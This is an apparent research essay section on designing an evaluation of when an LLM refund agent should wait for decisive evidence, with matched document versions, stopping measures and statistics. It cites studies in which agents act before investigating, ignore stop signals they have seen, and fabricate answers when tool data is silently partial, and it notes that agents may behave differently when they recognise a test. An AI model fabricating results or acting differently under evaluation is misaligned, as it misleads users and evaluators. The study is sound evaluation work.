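After training the refund agent, the shop would still need to find out whether the agent waits when it should. Accuracy alone can't show this, because an agent that always trusts its first impression will be right about most honest customers, and one that reads every file it can find may be just as accurate but take far longer. Published methods measure separate parts of the problem. A test for an agent with a folder of documents could combine them, though nobody seems to have used them all together.

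### Five versions of one folder

The researcher starts with a claim that has a clear correct verdict. In the espresso-machine claim, the customer's letter, the photograph and the courier's note support the refund, but the inspectors' report shows a mismatched serial number, so the agent should reject the claim. The researcher adds irrelevant files, such as other customers' letters, until the folder holds 20 files, then makes five versions of it.

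| Version | What the agent meets | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The inspectors' report comes second | Reject |
| Late | The inspectors' report comes seventh | Reject |
| Reordered | The report stays seventh, and the other files change places | Reject |
| Removed | A notice that there is no report takes its place | Approve |
| Settled | The first file shows that the shop has already repaid the customer | Reject and stop reading |

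Everything else, including the budget, stays the same, as in the search experiments by Xiao and Yu. The version without the report needs a notice in its place, because simply deleting the report would also shorten the folder and move every later file forward. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) uses a matched message of this kind to test diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Its versions are identical until the evidence arrives, so any later difference comes from what the evidence contains.

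In half of the runs, the harness gives the agent files one at a time on request, in a fixed order, and the agent can answer whenever it likes. The agent reaches the inspectors' report at the point the researcher chose, unless it answers first. In the other half, the agent sees a list of all 20 files and chooses which to open.

The researcher also gives the same model the whole folder in one prompt, in both the early and the late order, because position can matter even without an early verdict. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test that placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among identical neutral texts. In four of the model configurations, the evidence shifted the stated belief more when it came first.

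### Does the agent stop for the evidence or the deadline?

The researcher runs the early and late versions with a budget of 8 files, then with 16, to find out what makes the agent stop. The table shows how many files three hypothetical agents would open before answering.

| Agent | Early, budget 8 | Late, budget 8 | Early, budget 16 | Late, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops once the evidence decides the case | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
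| Always stops after five files | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reads until the budget runs out | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

Doubling the budget can identify an agent that waits for the deadline, as it did when the small models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Identifying an agent that just counts to five before answering requires moving the decisive file, because a larger budget wouldn't change when that agent answers.

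Zhang and colleagues had planned to use a simpler measure that would be misleading. It compares how often agents stop after four or five useless search results in a row with how often they stop after one or two. A simulated agent that decided when to stop based only on elapsed time scored as high as +0.5 on this measure, because a run of failures grows longer as time passes.

### Five measures

The **order-flip rate** is the share of cases in which changing the order changes the verdict. If *vᵢ* and *vᵢ*′ are the verdicts on case *i* in two orders, and there are *N* cases, then

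*F* = (number of cases where *vᵢ* ≠ *vᵢ*′) / *N*.

If the agent can also answer "undecided", a change from "approve" to "reject" is more serious than a change from "approve" to "undecided". Zarei and colleagues count the two kinds of change separately for judges that could call two summaries equal. A model's verdict can also vary between runs when the order stays the same, and *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) points out that a single reshuffle mixes this randomness with the effect of order. The researcher should therefore repeat some runs in the same order and subtract the rate at which those verdicts differ from the rate at which verdicts differ after reshuffling.

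The **response to late decisive evidence** covers the late cases in which the agent leans the wrong way just before the inspectors' report arrives:

*R* = (cases where the report corrects the verdict) / (cases where the verdict was wrong just before it).

A corrected verdict can hide a weak response. Suppose the agent's credence in the claim is 0.913 before the report, which is odds of 10.5 to 1, and the mismatch should divide those odds by 40. The credence should fall to about 0.21. If it falls only to 0.6, the agent will still reject the claim, because it needs 0.75 to approve. The change in log-odds shows how much of the evidence it used:

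log(1.5 / 10.5) / log(1 / 40) = 0.53.

So the agent gave the report about half the weight it should have, and might approve a claim whose early evidence was slightly better. This calculation requires a known likelihood ratio, which the researcher has only if a program generated the cases with fixed probabilities.

The **share of relevant documents opened** applies to runs in which the agent chooses its files:

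*O* = (relevant documents opened) / (relevant documents in the folder).

An agent that opens all 20 files gets a perfect score, so the researcher should also report the total number of files opened. The score should exclude the settled version, because leaving files unopened is correct there.

To find the **share opened that affect the answer**, the researcher returns to the moment before the agent opened a decisive document, replaces its contents with a version that supports the opposite verdict, and lets the run continue:

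*U* = (opened decisive documents whose replacement changes the verdict) / (opened decisive documents).

The test counts only decisive documents, because an agent may be right to keep its judgment unchanged after reading a fifth favourable one. An agent with a high *O* and a low *U* has learned to open files and ignore their contents. The same allowance for random variation applies here as for the order-flip rate.

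**Needless delay** is the average number of files the agent opens after the case is settled:

*D* = average of (files opened − files needed), over the settled cases.

In the espresso-machine example, one file is enough, so an agent that opens six has a delay of five files. *Termination Lag* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents by measuring when their work is already correct and when they stop.

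The count should start from the file that settles the case, not from the first right answer. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) treats a search agent as having missed a safe chance to stop if it searches again when a separate model could already answer correctly from the retrieved text, but notes that a correct answer doesn't mean the evidence is complete. For example, a refund agent that distrusts every customer would be right about the espresso machine before opening any files.

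### Asking for a verdict without causing one

Measuring *R* requires the agent's verdict before and after the decisive document, but asking for the first verdict may make the agent commit to it, as happens with people. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, people watched a stream of evidence and gave an estimate at the end. They gave more weight to the early evidence when they had to make a judgment partway through, and more weight to the late evidence when they instead made a response unrelated to the evidence.

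Language models are also less likely to change an answer they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a model answered a question, received advice, and then answered again. It changed its answer 17.2% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden.

The harness should therefore copy the conversation after each file, ask the copy for a verdict and a credence, and discard the copy, as Zhang and colleagues did to record judgments of search results. The agent never sees the question or the reply. As with McGrath's juror, the reply shows what the agent would say if asked, not that it had already decided. (A probe can look for a leaning without a question.)

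A fresh model given the same files without the agent's reasoning provides a useful comparison. If the copy still approves after reading the inspectors' report and the fresh model rejects, something in the agent's earlier reasoning is probably keeping the copy from rejecting too. If both approve, the model may not understand the serial numbers.

The researcher can also measure how asking for a verdict affects the agents. One group of agents gives a verdict in the main conversation after the third file, another answers an unrelated question at the same point, and a third reads without interruption. If *R* is lower in the first group than in the second, stating a verdict made the agents harder to correct. The unrelated question controls for the interruption itself, which could affect how well a model uses the remaining files.

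### A worked comparison

Suppose the researcher runs 200 cases in both the early and the late version, with these results:

| | Right when the report is late | Wrong when the report is late |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the report is early | 140 | 24 |
| Wrong when the report is early | 8 | 28 |

The agent is right in 164 cases (82%) when the report comes early and in 148 (74%) when it comes late. The 168 cases with the same result in both versions don't help to show which order is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 32. If order made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

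(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256 / 32 = 8.0,

which gives a *p*-value of about 0.005. A difference this large would be rare if order had no effect. (Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives 0.007.) The estimated loss of accuracy is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 13. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 82% with 74% as if they came from separate cases would give a *p*-value just above 0.05, so matched versions make the test considerably more sensitive.

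The order-flip rate here is 32 / 200, or 16%. If verdicts also differ in 10% of cases when the researcher repeats the same order, only 6 of those 16 points are due to order. Random variation raises the flip rate but tends to add equally to the two counts that McNemar's test compares.

The result doesn't yet show that early verdicts caused the drop in accuracy. Suppose that when the model receives the whole folder in one prompt, the late order still lowers its accuracy, but only by 2 points. Reading the files one at a time would then account for the other 6. To see whether those 6 points could be due to chance, the researcher can repeatedly draw random samples from the 200 cases and recalculate the difference. If many cases share a template, the researcher should sample templates and include every case from each one drawn, because an agent that misreads one courier's form will misread it every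 time.

Some of the 24 failures may also have happened because the agent stopped before the seventh file, rather than because it failed to revise its verdict. In these cases, the harness can force the agent to continue when it tries to stop. *HALT* (2026) uses such forced runs to study search agents that stop too early. On three sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter agent stopped before its evidence met HALT's standard in 51%, 64% and 79% of cases. The refund agent needs a better stopping rule if it corrects its verdict once it has to continue. If it reads the report and still approves the refund, it has trouble weighing evidence.

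### What existing benchmarks supply

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent had the evidence for an action before taking it. The benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 invented cases, including refunds, record updates and smart-home commands. A program records each fact the agent establishes, its source and what it concerns. An agent fails if it refunds one charge after checking a different charge for the same amount, even if the refund happens to be correct.

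Agents often acted too soon in all ten combinations of model and harness. On tasks that required a single action, in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where the agent attempted an action, it did so before finishing the required investigation. When agents finished investigating first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time. On tasks where the agent should investigate and then do nothing, the agent stopped before finding out why it shouldn't act in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs.

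Lin and colleagues also made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases, much like the removed version of the refund folder. Three agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of these cases, and in nearly all of those runs they called the tool that should have returned the record. SafeActBench can therefore score whether agents have the evidence they need before they act, but it doesn't vary the order in which the same records arrive.

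*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) shows how to score caution without rewarding agents that refuse everything. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ by one change. The agent should act on one task in each pair and decline the other, and it gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. The hardest category was conflicting evidence, where the average score was 28%.

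Some tasks contained a reason to stop that agents could discover only while working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had seen that reason in a tool result but went ahead anyway. A test that recorded only which files an agent opened would miss most of these failures.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) records when contradicting evidence reaches an agent. In one test, a tool falsely reports that it has changed a flight reservation. Reading the reservation again would reveal the error. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They first used it despite contradicting evidence already in their context in only 17 of those runs. The evidence appeared after the first use in 27 and never appeared in 57.

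The 27 runs also provide evidence about whether an early commitment prevents revision. In 26 of them, the agent no longer stood by the false report at the end, but agents still stood by it in 14 of the 17 runs where the contradiction came first. Those 17 runs include only agents that had already failed to act on the contradiction, so the difference doesn't show that late evidence is more persuasive.

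The timing also varied when the model and the case stayed the same. In 11 of 89 sets of repeated runs, the evidence arrived at different stages in different runs. This is a good reason to use a fixed order when measuring *R* and, if the agent chooses its own files, to record what it saw and when.

### An agent that wrongly thinks it has read everything

All five measures treat an opened file as one the agent has seen in full. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on tasks with files, databases and web services. When a tool was set to return only part of the data without reporting an error, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer, meaning that the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. In one run, the agent received only half of the rows but reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000. The true total was $48,750.

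The rate would probably be higher if every run had lost data. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault took effect, it left the output unchanged, for example because the tool had returned only one row.

When a tool explicitly refused access to a file, only 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. To check that the tool's output made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues changed only that output and kept the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. Instructing agents never to invent data didn't help when results were partial. They fabricated answers in 40% of runs with the instruction and 38% without it. An agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

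Restricted access can create the same problem. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) describes systems that correctly hide documents from an agent but still produce an answer that appears complete. The shop's agent might search for warehouse reports, miss one it lacks permission to see, and conclude that none exists.

The refund test should therefore have a sixth version, in which the inspectors' report breaks off before the list of serial numbers. The folder's index would give the report's full length, so a careful agent could notice that pages were missing and find another way to open them or refer the claim to a person. The harness should also log how much of each file the agent received. Otherwise an agent that saw one page out of three would get full credit for opening the report.

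### Where the results could mislead

Invented documents are usually shorter and tidier than real ones. In Xiao and Yu's collections, a typical document had only 17 or 18 words. A mismatched serial number is easier to spot in a text that short than in a table of forty entries. The shop could use old claims instead, with the names changed. But moving or altering one document in a real folder can make it contradict the others, so someone would have to check every version by hand.

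An agent might also recognize that it is being tested if every file in a folder agrees except for one conspicuous number. It may then read more carefully than it would for a real claim, which would inflate figures such as the share of documents opened. Comparisons between versions would be less affected if the agent were equally suspicious of all of them, but it may find the late version more suspicious than the early one. The researcher could ask a scratch copy of the agent whether the claim seems real and compare the replies across versions, although a copy that says yes may be wrong about what influenced the agent.

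People can also disagree about the right answer. Two reviewers of SafeActBench agreed 95.8% of the time on whether the evidence supported an action, but only 86.7% of the time on whether the evidence established a particular requirement. Scoring the final answer is more reliable than classifying the agent's behaviour. Kaynar and colleagues used two model judges, which agreed on 94% of runs when comparing the answer with the known truth, but on 67% when sorting the runs into types of failure.

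A few errors in the answer key can change the result. In the worked comparison, the agent seems to get 24 cases right only when the report comes early. If the key is wrong for one of these, the agent actually gets that case right only when the report comes late. Two such errors would change the split to 22 and 10 and lower the statistic from 8.0 to 4.5 (*p* ≈ 0.03). Four would change it to 20 and 12 and lower the statistic to 2.0 (*p* ≈ 0.16). Two people should therefore independently decide the correct answer for each case before any agent sees it. Dropping every case on which they disagree would make the key more reliable, but it would also remove the close claims on which an agent most needs to know when to wait.
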